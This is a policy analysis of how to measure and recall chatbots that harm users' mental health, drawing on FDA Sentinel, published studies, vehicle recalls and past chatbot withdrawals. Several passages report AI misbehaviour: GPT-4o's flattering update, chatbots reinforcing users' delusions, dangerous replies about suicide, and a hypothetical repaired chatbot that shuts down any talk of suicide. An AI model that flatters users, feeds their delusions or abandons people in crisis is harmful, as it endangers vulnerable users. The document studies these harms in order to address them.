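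A recent case resembles the problem with chatbots. In July 2023 FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy. The reports alone could not show whether these drugs raised the risk. Analysts used Sentinel to compare 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes medicine (FDA, 2026). Both groups had the same illness and were starting a new treatment, so they were more alike than users and non-users would have been.

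Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports adjusted rates of 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk at any given time, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08), so an increase of more than about 8% is unlikely. FDA also pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase. In January 2026 it asked the makers of three weight-loss drugs to remove the warning about suicide from their labels.

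Sentinel can also support a new warning. After a published case of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant on a beta-blocker, FDA used Sentinel to study how often this happened in children. The evidence contributed to a label change for all beta-blockers.

But Sentinel shows who used a product only if someone billed for it. Between 2022 and 2024, FDA judged Sentinel inadequate for nine safety concerns because its data did not show who took over-the-counter medicines. Chatbot use would be missing too, since no insurer receives a claim when a patient opens an app. Sentinel could supply the outcomes for a study of chatbots, including many causes of death, but it could not show which patients had used one.

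### What companies have published

The best-known figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted its shares of users into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
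|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, and the first row's share of messages also includes implicit signs. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to recognizing each kind of distress, had clinicians review them, and estimated how often matching conversations occurred in real use. It calls the analysis initial and warns that small changes in method can greatly alter the results.

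Signs of suicidal planning are so rare that even a low error rate can make many of the flags false alarms. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that a detection system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will flag 0.15% of users, and almost half of those will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it published the shares of users flagged without the system's error rates.

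A weekly share also gives only a wide range for the number of people affected over a year. That number would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow the range by counting distinct users over 12 months.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. A reply counted as unsatisfactory if it did not fully meet the company's own standard, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians also preferred the new model to GPT-4o, so the improvement may well be real, but outsiders cannot reproduce the reported reduction.

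A year later, researchers still had little other data to use. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a November 2026 study of people who turn to chatbots when suicidal, cites the same 0.15% figure from OpenAI. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. In January 2026, its researchers reported that about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. OpenAI counts users per week and Anthropic counts conversations, so nobody can tell from these figures which chatbot has more users in trouble.

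### The trial on emotional reliance

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on emotional reliance on ChatGPT. For the first, researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

The second study was a randomised trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people.

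The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum. The trial therefore did not show that heavy use causes loneliness, although people often cite this last result as if it had. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. Diel and colleagues' review found a similar correlation between dependence on chatbots and psychiatric symptoms, with the same uncertainty about which comes first. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it. A trial of heavy use would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by paying half of a group of heavy users to cut down for two months.

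### Logs that users donate

Researchers outside the companies have obtained logs by asking users for them. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada who completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 participants with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others) and between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2%, compared with 9.7%). In conversations about health, ChatGPT referred both groups to professionals about equally often (17% and 16% of the time).

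The study also suggests limits on what software can infer from logs. Its best model for predicting depressive symptoms from language was only slightly better than chance. Given one random participant with at least moderate symptoms and one without, it would score the first higher about 59% of the time. Of the people it flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants, and it missed about half of those who had them. Explicit statements about suicide are much easier to detect, but an operator that counts only those will miss many distressed users.

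*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 19 users whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. They had exchanged about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been very long. Nine users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient.

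GPT-4o accounted for 81% of these chats, but that share alone doesn't show it was worse than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for more than a year. A model no worse than the others would also account for 81% of these chats if it handled 81% of all conversations while these people were using ChatGPT. The researchers say they have too little data to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. Logs like these are valuable for learning how a delusion develops over weeks, which a regulator needs to know before deciding what to count.

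### Psychiatric records

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance for company or to learn about their illness.

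The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, and Reiter thinks such data are probably the best way to get a representative picture. But the rate should be calculated among patients who used chatbots, and the records do not show how many did. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that in surveys of the public and of chatbot users, roughly 25% to 50% used chatbots for mental health, and that there are few estimates for patients. If those shares applied to the Danish patients, the rate among users would be between 0.14% and 0.28%. It could be far higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and would have recorded only what patients mentioned.

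Mentions of possible harm became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks part of the rise is probably due to greater staff awareness, Christensen reports for Neuroscience News. Østergaard still believes the evidence is strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. This is reasonable advice for patients, who lose little by being cautious, but the records do not show what would have happened to the 38 without a chatbot.

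*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters classified 28 of them as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot, and a simple keyword count would have included them. In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters judged that the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing problem.

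Most of those cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the study links this timing to the model's tendency to flatter. The timing is weak evidence for that link. More than half of the study period fell after the release, and chatbot use was growing quickly, so most cases would have come after the release even if the rate of harm per user had stayed constant.

John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but none came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience and the low counts in Denmark and Tennessee suggest that severe cases reaching hospital are uncommon. They are weaker evidence about people who never seek treatment.

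### How many deaths to expect without any effect

If 9 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year, ChatGPT's billion weekly users would include 90,000 suicides a year, or about 1,700 a week. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, the same rate gave 72,000 a year. The true figures would differ somewhat because users are not representative of the world's population.

If ChatGPT raised the risk by 10%, there would be 99,000 deaths a year instead of 90,000, and if it lowered the risk by 10%, there would be 81,000. In either case, journalists and lawyers could find thousands of people who had confided in ChatGPT before they died. Some transcripts would be damning, and a few might establish that the chatbot contributed to a particular death. The total effect would remain unknown, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without ChatGPT.

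Only a comparison between similar groups could reveal it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because some people turn to a chatbot precisely because they are suicidal. Better comparisons would use differences that have little to do with users' state of mind:

- Operators often release an update to a random part of their users first. If the early group later harmed themselves more often than the rest, the update would be the likely cause.
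- From July 2027 California will by default limit children to two hours a day with a companion chatbot. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change.

A study would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicides from a rate of 9 per 100,000. To detect a doubling, it would need about 270,000 per group. Self-harm that leads to medical care is more common, and at the rate Sentinel found among people on GLP-1 drugs, a study with about 1.5 million people per group could detect a 10% rise. Large operators have enough users for such a study, but they do not know which users went to hospital.

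### California's count of crisis referrals

From July 2027, under SB 243, operators must tell California each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will be the first regular official figure on distress among chatbot users, but it will be very hard to interpret. If each detected user receives one referral, the count is the product of three numbers:

referrals = users × share of users in crisis × share of those whom the system detects

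In this invented example, referrals rise by 50% in the second year for three different reasons.

| | Users | Share in crisis | Share detected | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 0.2% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Second year, more users | 15 million | 0.2% | 50% | 15,000 |
| Second year, more distress | 10 million | 0.3% | 50% | 15,000 |
| Second year, better detection | 10 million | 0.2% | 75% | 15,000 |

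Only the third row would mean that users' mental health had worsened, and even then the cause might be a recession. The last row is an improvement. A fall in referrals would be just as ambiguous, since it could mean that fewer users were in crisis or that the chatbot had stopped recognising those who were. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers received hotline referrals less often for the same prompts. An operator whose chatbot had that fault would report fewer referrals to the state and might appear safer.

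One person can also receive many referrals. A company whose chatbot repeats the hotline number after every sad message will report far more referrals than one whose chatbot gives it once and then continues the conversation. The law also does not expressly say whether an operator should count only users in California, so two companies might count different populations.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but the report it requires cannot include anything that would put the count of crisis referrals in context. To interpret that count, the state would need at least the number of active users, the number of distinct people referred, and the share of real crises that the system detects. Clinicians would have to check conversations by hand to establish the last figure. The dates of any changes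 to the detection system would also help, because a jump in referrals in the week of an update probably has a technical cause. Operators may publish these numbers elsewhere, but adding them to the official report would require an amendment.

### Sending the query to the company

A regulator could get better figures by copying Sentinel's method. The regulator would define what to count, write a program to count it, and have each operator run the program on its own servers and return only totals. Conversations would stay with the operator, which would reduce the risk to privacy but not remove it.

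The logs would first need a common format, with fields for the date, the model version, the user's age group and the time spent. The regulator might then ask how many users per 100,000 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in the four weeks after a new version arrived, compared with users who still had the old one. If the operator had assigned the versions at random, the comparison would amount to a small trial. The regulator could repeat the query for every major update and combine the answers from several companies. Because very small totals could identify someone, it would need to withhold them, as the Danish researchers did for categories with fewer than five patients.

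The first weakness is that the operator controls the classifier, the software that decides which conversations count. A classifier typically scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold, so a company could halve its reported number of suicidal users just by raising the threshold. This is less of a risk for Sentinel, because the insurers that hold its data do not make the drugs, whereas chatbot operators would be reporting on their own products.

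The regulator could supply the classifier and test it on conversations that clinicians had already labelled. When a better classifier became available, operators would run the old and new versions on the same month of logs, so that analysts could tell whether a change in the results came from the classifier or from the users. Clinicians would also have to look for cases the classifier missed. If it missed one user in 2,000, they would need to check about 6,000 unflagged users at random to be likely to find even one, so they should concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging. An inspector with access to the operator's systems would have to check that it had not left out deleted chats or whole groups of accounts.

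The new version may also distort the results by changing what people write. A warmer chatbot may lead more users to disclose suicidal thoughts without causing more users to have them. The query would then show a rise in distress, even though those users might be safer for having disclosed them.

Logs also end when the user stops typing. Someone who has not written for a month may have recovered, moved to a rival app or died, and the totals would look the same. People who use several chatbots would be counted once by each company. Fixing this requires linking the logs to health records. Users could volunteer for this, much as Sehgal and colleagues' participants donated their histories. But 766 volunteers are far too few for studying suicide, and people in crisis may be less willing to join.

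It would be cheaper to start by having clinics ask patients which chatbots they use and how often. Sentinel could store the answers in a table it added in 2022 for standard questionnaires, like the ones doctors use to screen for depression. The answers would be rough and lack the model version, but they would give researchers the denominator that was missing in Denmark.

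## Recalls of products and withdrawals of chatbots

Reports, logs and patient records protect people only if someone then repairs the dangerous product or takes it away. This step often fails with physical goods. A company can announce a recall in a day, but the product may be in millions of homes, and many owners never hear the announcement.

### How many recalled products come back

The CPSC, which oversees household goods, judges a recall by its correction rate, the share of recalled units that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives a rate of 65% across 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. But that figure includes goods still in warehouses and shops, which companies can collect easily. *Recall Reality* (2024), by the charity Kids In Danger, covers children's products recalled in 2022 and gives a separate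 rate for units that families already had, which averaged only 22%.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose a company recalls 10,000 high chairs, 5,500 of them unsold. If it collects all the unsold chairs and 22% of the 4,500 in people's homes, its correction rate is 65%, but 3,510 families still have a dangerous chair.

Neither figure is very reliable. Kids In Danger asked for progress reports on 96 recalls and received usable data on 34. Companies had withheld the data for another 23 under section 6(b), the confidentiality rule, and those recalls were the largest on average. GAO found that only 61% of companies had submitted more than three quarters of their required progress reports. It also warned that people may throw away a cheap product, which removes the danger but does not count as a correction. The Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) estimates the correction rate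 for recalled products generally at only 6% to 10%, even with discarded products included.

Car recalls work better, largely because states register cars and manufacturers can find the owners. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled, excluding any that have been scrapped, exported or stolen. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that, by the fifth quarter of reporting, the major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the cars they recalled between 2010 and 2022. The average completion rate for recalls of all vehicle types issued in 2024 was 73.4%, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

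Faster recalls also get more cars repaired. About 80% of cars were repaired when owners learned within 60 days that a repair was available, compared with about 50% when owners had to wait more than a year. Delay does not explain the whole difference, because some of the slowest recalls, such as those of Takata's exploding airbags, also involved many old cars, whose owners rarely visit a dealer.

A chatbot operator has an advantage over both industries because most of its users have accounts and it can write to them in the product itself. Williams reports that direct notice has the largest effect on how many consumers respond.

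### How long dangerous products stay on sale

A recall may also come years after the first death. *Safe At Home in 2025?* (Murray, 2025) describes an infant swing that Fisher-Price recalled in October 2024, after five babies died between 2012 and 2022. *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (Product Safety Letter, 2026) mentions a longer case, in which straps on some garden pools gave small children a foothold. Knowledge of this hazard and the resulting recalls spanned 2011 to 2025.

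Investigations account for some of the delay. NHTSA must investigate a defect before it can try to force a recall. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and a full engineering analysis in a year. In a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019, the two stages took an average of 617 and 1,001 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). At that pace, an operator could release several generations of a chatbot before the regulator finished investigating one.

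In 2025, carmakers started 789 of 891 vehicle recalls without NHTSA's influence. But the 102 recalls that NHTSA did influence covered half of all recalled vehicles, up from 30% the year before, so official pressure seems to matter most for the largest and most expensive recalls. Among consumer products, Murray counts 63 in 2024 that the CPSC could only warn the public about, because the companies would not agree to a recall and a court battle would have taken years.

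Even a prompt repair may not work. Black + Decker recalled a garment steamer in 2022 because it sprayed hot water, and offered customers a replacement part. By April 2024 the company had received 317 more complaints. Of these, 94 concerned steamers that already had the new part or a new design, and 19 of those involved burns. The company then offered full refunds.

### Tesla's Autopilot update

An over-the-air recall repairs a car by sending it new software, usually while it is parked at the owner's home. In 2025, manufacturers partly or fully fixed about 4.4 million vehicles this way, roughly 15% of all those recalled. Bernstein takes this as the model for chatbots because a remote update can change or disable a harmful feature without any effort from the user.

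Tesla's Autopilot recall, the best-known example, shows that a recall can reach nearly every car and still leave the danger in place. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver must still watch the road. NHTSA investigated it for more than two years and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it in foreseeable ways. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to keep drivers attentive and make the system's status clearer.

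This recall had one of the highest completion rates ever. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

But in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars. It adds that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that the driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why later Tesla updates that seemed to address the same problem were not part of the recall. In one of its own tests, with the driver-facing camera covered, the agency found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

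The crash count is weak evidence that the update failed. Two million cars will have some crashes whatever their software, and NHTSA gave no crash rate for the months before the update. The test is better evidence, though it covers only one situation.

Tesla's recall of about 376,000 cars for failing power steering, which it also fixed remotely, went more smoothly than its Autopilot recall. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. The steering failed because circuit boards were overstressed, and engineers could measure whether new software relieved the stress. The Autopilot fault lay in how people behaved around the machine. Most chatbot faults are of this kind, so the share of users who have received an update is weak evidence of whether those users are safer.

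### Chatbots that companies and governments have withdrawn

Operators and governments have withdrawn chatbots, or parts of them, several times since 2023. None of these withdrawals was made under a recall law, but each provides some evidence of what happens when a chatbot suddenly changes or disappears.

| What went | Who acted | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Replika in Italy, February 2023 | The data protection authority | The service, on conditions, from June 2023 |
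| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | The operator | The old version, for existing users, in March 2023 |
| A flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The operator | The previous version, within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | The operator | GPT-4o, for paying users, within days |
| Kumma, a talking bear, November 2025 | The toy's maker and OpenAI | The bear, later the same month |
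| Open-ended chat for under-18s on Character.AI, November 2025 | The operator | Other features, such as interactive stories |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | The operator | Nothing |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | The US government | Both models, after 19 days |

**Replika.** Italy's data protection authority acted on press reports and its own tests, which showed that Replika asked new users for little more than a name, an email address and a gender. It ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data at once. Replika cannot work without its users' data, so privacy law let the authority shut the service down in Italy, a power that the country's product safety officials had not used on any chatbot. The authority allowed the service back once Luka had agreed to add age checks, relying more on promised measures than on proof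 that they worked. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the checks were still inadequate.

In the same month, Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play in every country. It is unclear how far the Italian order prompted this. Many users had paid for a romantic partner and found that it now changed the subject. Some wrote on Reddit that it was like losing a spouse, and the forum's moderators posted suicide hotline numbers. In late March, after about seven weeks, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

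**GPT-4o.** OpenAI's rollback was the quickest correction of the group. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April, after the public complaints that Dai and colleagues describe. OpenAI later said that its automated tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and users in effect found the fault.

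A rollback restores any faults that the earlier version had. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update to GPT-4o. If his parents are right that GPT-4o contributed to his death, a version from before the update did so, and the rollback may have removed a new fault while leaving an older and more serious one.

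OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, citing low use rather than safety. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though for a service of ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The company published no test showing that those users would be better off with the replacement.

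Character.AI took the longest to restrict minors' use. A 14-year-old user died in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. A year later, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and later to less. The gradual reduction was gentler than Replika's overnight change, but The Wall Street Journal still found teenagers saying tearful goodbyes.

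Some of them may have moved to other chatbots. In Brookings' panel discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), Bernstein said that users who notice guardrails on one platform move to the next, but nobody on the panel gave figures. The comparison between 17- and 18-year-olds that would suit California's time limits could also reveal such moves if researchers asked about every chatbot the teenagers used. If they looked only at Character.AI, they would record a success even if every teenager had moved to a worse app.

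FoloToy stopped selling its talking bear, Kumma, within days of PIRG's report, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. OpenAI's decision mattered more to families who already owned a Kumma, because stopping sales does not affect bears already sold. FoloToy put the bear back on sale later in November after what it described as a week of review and testing. A week is very short for reviewing a product that small children may talk to every day, and FoloToy itself judged whether the bear had been fixed.

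**Anthropic.** On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats this as part of a licensing system that the government runs without calling it one. The case shows that a government can take a leading model away from its users at short notice. It is a poor precedent for consumer protection because the order relied on export controls, which govern who may obtain a technology. Officials can enforce these controls without considering whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users such as lonely teenagers, and making the chatbot kinder would not bring a company into compliance.

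### What users feel when a companion changes

Bernstein writes that new versions of chatbots have greatly distressed adults in intimate relationships with them, but cites only Replika's Reddit forum. Better evidence comes from *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School used Replika's removal of erotic role-play as a natural experiment. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. Those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and to think less of the new one. In separate surveys, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend and would mourn its loss more than the loss of various other possessions.

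The communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, around the time it closed in September 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief that follows a death. Some tried to rebuild the same character on another service. Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some people had relied on the model for work and others had loved it as a companion. Lai concludes that OpenAI turned private complaints into a collective protest mainly by taking away the choice of model.

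People who post in a forum or answer a survey about a lost companion are probably more attached than the average user, so these studies cannot show how common severe grief is. The studies also did not follow users' medical records. A withdrawal might cause suicides, prevent them or do both, and nobody has measured the net effect.

Sara Gerke, a law professor on the Brookings panel, thinks people protest the loss of a chatbot because they are addicted, and compares it to losing access to drugs or alcohol. If she is right, the distress should fade and the user should end up better off. Banks's participants often described something closer to bereavement, which a person may need help to get through. How an operator should withdraw a companion depends partly on which account is right, but a sudden, unexplained change is likely to make things worse in either case. The distress also supports Bernstein's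 point that the longer a regulator waits, the more people will be attached to the product and the more it will hurt them to lose it.

### Are bans for minors really recalls?

Several American bills would stop minors from using chatbots that simulate a human relationship. Bernstein argues that these bills work as recalls, because they remove one kind of unsafe product from one group of users until companies redesign it, and leave customer service bots and travel planners alone. Her examples are the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, and an early version of New York's S9051-B, which has since become law. She does not count bills that let parents consent, because some parents would give in to pressure and their children would keep access. Even the legislators and campaigners who support the bills call them bans, a word she thinks stirs fears of a nanny state and of missing out on innovation.

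In the long run, Bernstein wants companies to prove that a companion is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. But many are already in use, so recall is more urgent. She also thinks a company that makes its chatbot less flattering loses users to rivals that do not, whereas a rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. A recalled product can return to the market. In drug approval, more than a third of applications first receive an FDA letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that fix them and reapply eventually win approval.

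The bills also lack the clear standards used for drugs and other products. In its letter, FDA tells a company what is wrong and what evidence would put it right. A recall depends on a standard, such as a limit on lead in paint, that separates a defective product from an acceptable one. Bernstein would require a recalled companion to have guardrails, to drop features that foster dependence, and to show that it does not disrupt children's social development. Testers could check for guardrails within weeks, but showing that a chatbot does not disrupt social development would take years and would require giving it to some children. Bernstein allows for limited testing before a product returns, but does not say how long the testing should last or what result would be good enough.

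The two examples differ in whether a company can change its chatbot and offer it to children again. An operator can do so in New York by removing the features on the state's list, so the law resembles a recall with a repair, although no official checks the result. The GUARD Act bars minors from companions because they simulate relationships. A company can comply by making something that is no longer a companion, but it cannot earn permission to offer children a safer one. That is closer to a minimum age for buying alcohol than to a recall.

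The most difficult cases for Bernstein's argument are harms that come from the relationship itself. Suppose a 13-year-old spends three hours a day with a chatbot that never flatters her, never pleads with her to stay and always mentions the helpline. She may still see less of her friends and get less practice at resolving arguments with them. Engineers would find no fault to fix, because the chatbot is doing what it was built to do. An age limit or a time limit might help her, but a recall would help only if it removed the chatbot permanently.

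It would therefore be more accurate to defend these bills as age limits. That defence has to show that companion chatbots are bad for most children, which is a larger claim than saying a particular version is defective, and the evidence for it is still thin. Calling the bills recalls makes them sound more familiar than they are and may win votes, but it could also weaken actual recalls if people come to see the word as a euphemism for a ban.

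Bernstein's separate proposal is stronger. She wants an agency (the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body) to have the power to recall a specific chatbot, for adults as well as children, and wants companies to be required to report harm so that the agency knows when to use that power. Neither she nor the attorneys general who asked companies for recall procedures in 2025 worked out what the procedure would be.

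### A workable chatbot recall

A recall should start from a failure that testers can reproduce. The regulator would publish a short list of replies that no chatbot may give, such as instructions for suicide, sexual role-play with a child or advice to hide a crisis from one's family. It would also set a maximum rate for each in realistic test conversations. If the limit for conversations with a user in crisis were 1 in 100, a chatbot that failed 30 of 1,000 such tests would clearly exceed it, because its true rate would probably be between 2.1% and 4.3%. For some replies to children, the regulator could set the limit at zero.

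A death should trigger an investigation but not automatically a recall, because a death alone does not show that the chatbot contributed to it. But the regulator has enough evidence to act if the transcript contains a listed reply and the preserved version of the chatbot gives that reply again when investigators rerun the conversation.

Sudden declines in safety need a separate trigger for regulatory action. The April 2025 update might have stayed within a fixed limit on dangerous replies, because its main fault was excessive agreement. A regulator could also require action when a new version does much worse than its predecessor on any measure of safety, including flattery.

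Most recalls should remain voluntary, as they are for cars and food, because the operator can act fastest. The operator would have 24 hours after confirming a serious fault to tell the regulator what it was doing about it. If the operator refused to act or did too little, the regulator could order a temporary measure lasting 14 days and hold a hearing before it expired. FDA's food recalls follow the same sequence. If the regulator had to finish its investigation first, as NHTSA must, it would usually act too late.

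**Options.** The regulator should choose the smallest measure that removes the danger.

| Measure | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions or filters | One kind of bad reply | Users find a way around it |
| Disable a feature, such as memory or romantic personas | The fault depends on that feature | Distress among attached users |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The earlier version has faults of its own |
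| Close the chatbot to new users | A slow-building harm that officials are still studying | Existing users remain exposed |
| Close it to minors | The danger falls mainly on children | Children move to another app or pass as adults |
| Suspend it for everyone | A grave fault that nothing smaller removes | Some users lose their main source of support |

Operators should make the change for everyone at once instead of offering it as a setting. Part of Tesla's remedy depended on the owner's choice, but the people most likely to refuse protection from a chatbot may be those who need it most.

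The operator should notify all current users, and former users who had the faulty version, in the app and by email. The notice should explain what the chatbot did wrong, which weeks were affected and what will change. Parents should also receive it for linked accounts. If the chatbot has told a user for months that he has discovered a new physics, he needs to know that the version he talked to tended to agree with everyone. He may not believe it, so the notice should also explain where he can talk to a person.

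If a companion chatbot is about to lose its personality or shut down, its users need a warning, the chance to save their conversations and someone to contact if they are struggling. Two weeks' notice, which OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, seems reasonable when nobody is in immediate danger. A feature that encourages self-harm has to be removed the same day, and the explanation and offer of help must arrive with the change. The chatbot should not deliver the news in character, because a companion that tells its user that the government is taking it away could cause a great deal of harm.

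Before a withdrawn chatbot returns, outside testers should show that its failure rate is below the limit it exceeded, using new conversations that the operator has not seen. For a limit of 1 in 100, they could accept 299 conversations with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. Each result gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about ten times as many conversations.

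The regulator would have to fix the length of the test in advance and count every attempt. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. An operator that could retake the test 14 times would have about an even chance of passing at least once without repairing the chatbot.

Testers should also check whether the repair has made the chatbot worse in other ways. The easiest way to stop a chatbot from saying dangerous things about suicide is to make it end the conversation whenever a user mentions the subject. It would then pass the test but give no help to people who may be in danger. The retest should include users who need comfort or a crisis line's number, and the chatbot should fail if it offers them neither.

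After that, the operator could release the repaired version to a random 5% of adult users and compare their conversations with those of users still waiting for it. This is possible only if the measure in force is partial, such as a rollback, and leaves the other users with a working chatbot. The regulator would close the recall when the logs matched the test results. It should publish the rate of bad replies before and after the repair, because the completion rate could be 98.8% even if the repair had done nothing.

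### Copies that a recall cannot reach

A rollback works when the operator controls every copy of the model in use. Some developers, however, publish their models' files, which anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run. If a developer later finds that its model encourages self-harm, it can take the files off its website and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies already downloaded and usually does not know who has them. Recalling such a model is harder than recalling a high chair, because the files can be copied again and do not wear out.

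A regulator could still reach most of the public through businesses. Few people run a companion on their own computer, and many more use an app whose operator runs a downloaded model for them. The operator can replace the model for all its users at once, so a recall should bind every operator that uses the faulty model. It should also require websites that host the model's files to display a warning. Operators that rent the model should be bound too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept offering the model to developers, so a companion app could have continued to use it.

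Operators in other countries may ignore an order. Bernstein suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove these operators' apps from American app stores, and pressuring payment companies, as the United States has done with online gambling. Both measures would stop most new customers, but people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and a determined user could reach the service through a web browser.

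Users may also try to recreate a withdrawn chatbot by describing it to another one. Several Soulmate users did this, explaining their companions' personalities and shared history. A person whose companion encouraged a delusion could do the same by giving another chatbot a saved transcript as instructions, and no order to the first operator would prevent it. The second operator's safeguards would then have to catch the problem, although its own records would not include the user's months of history with the first chatbot.

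## What oversight costs companies, regulators and users

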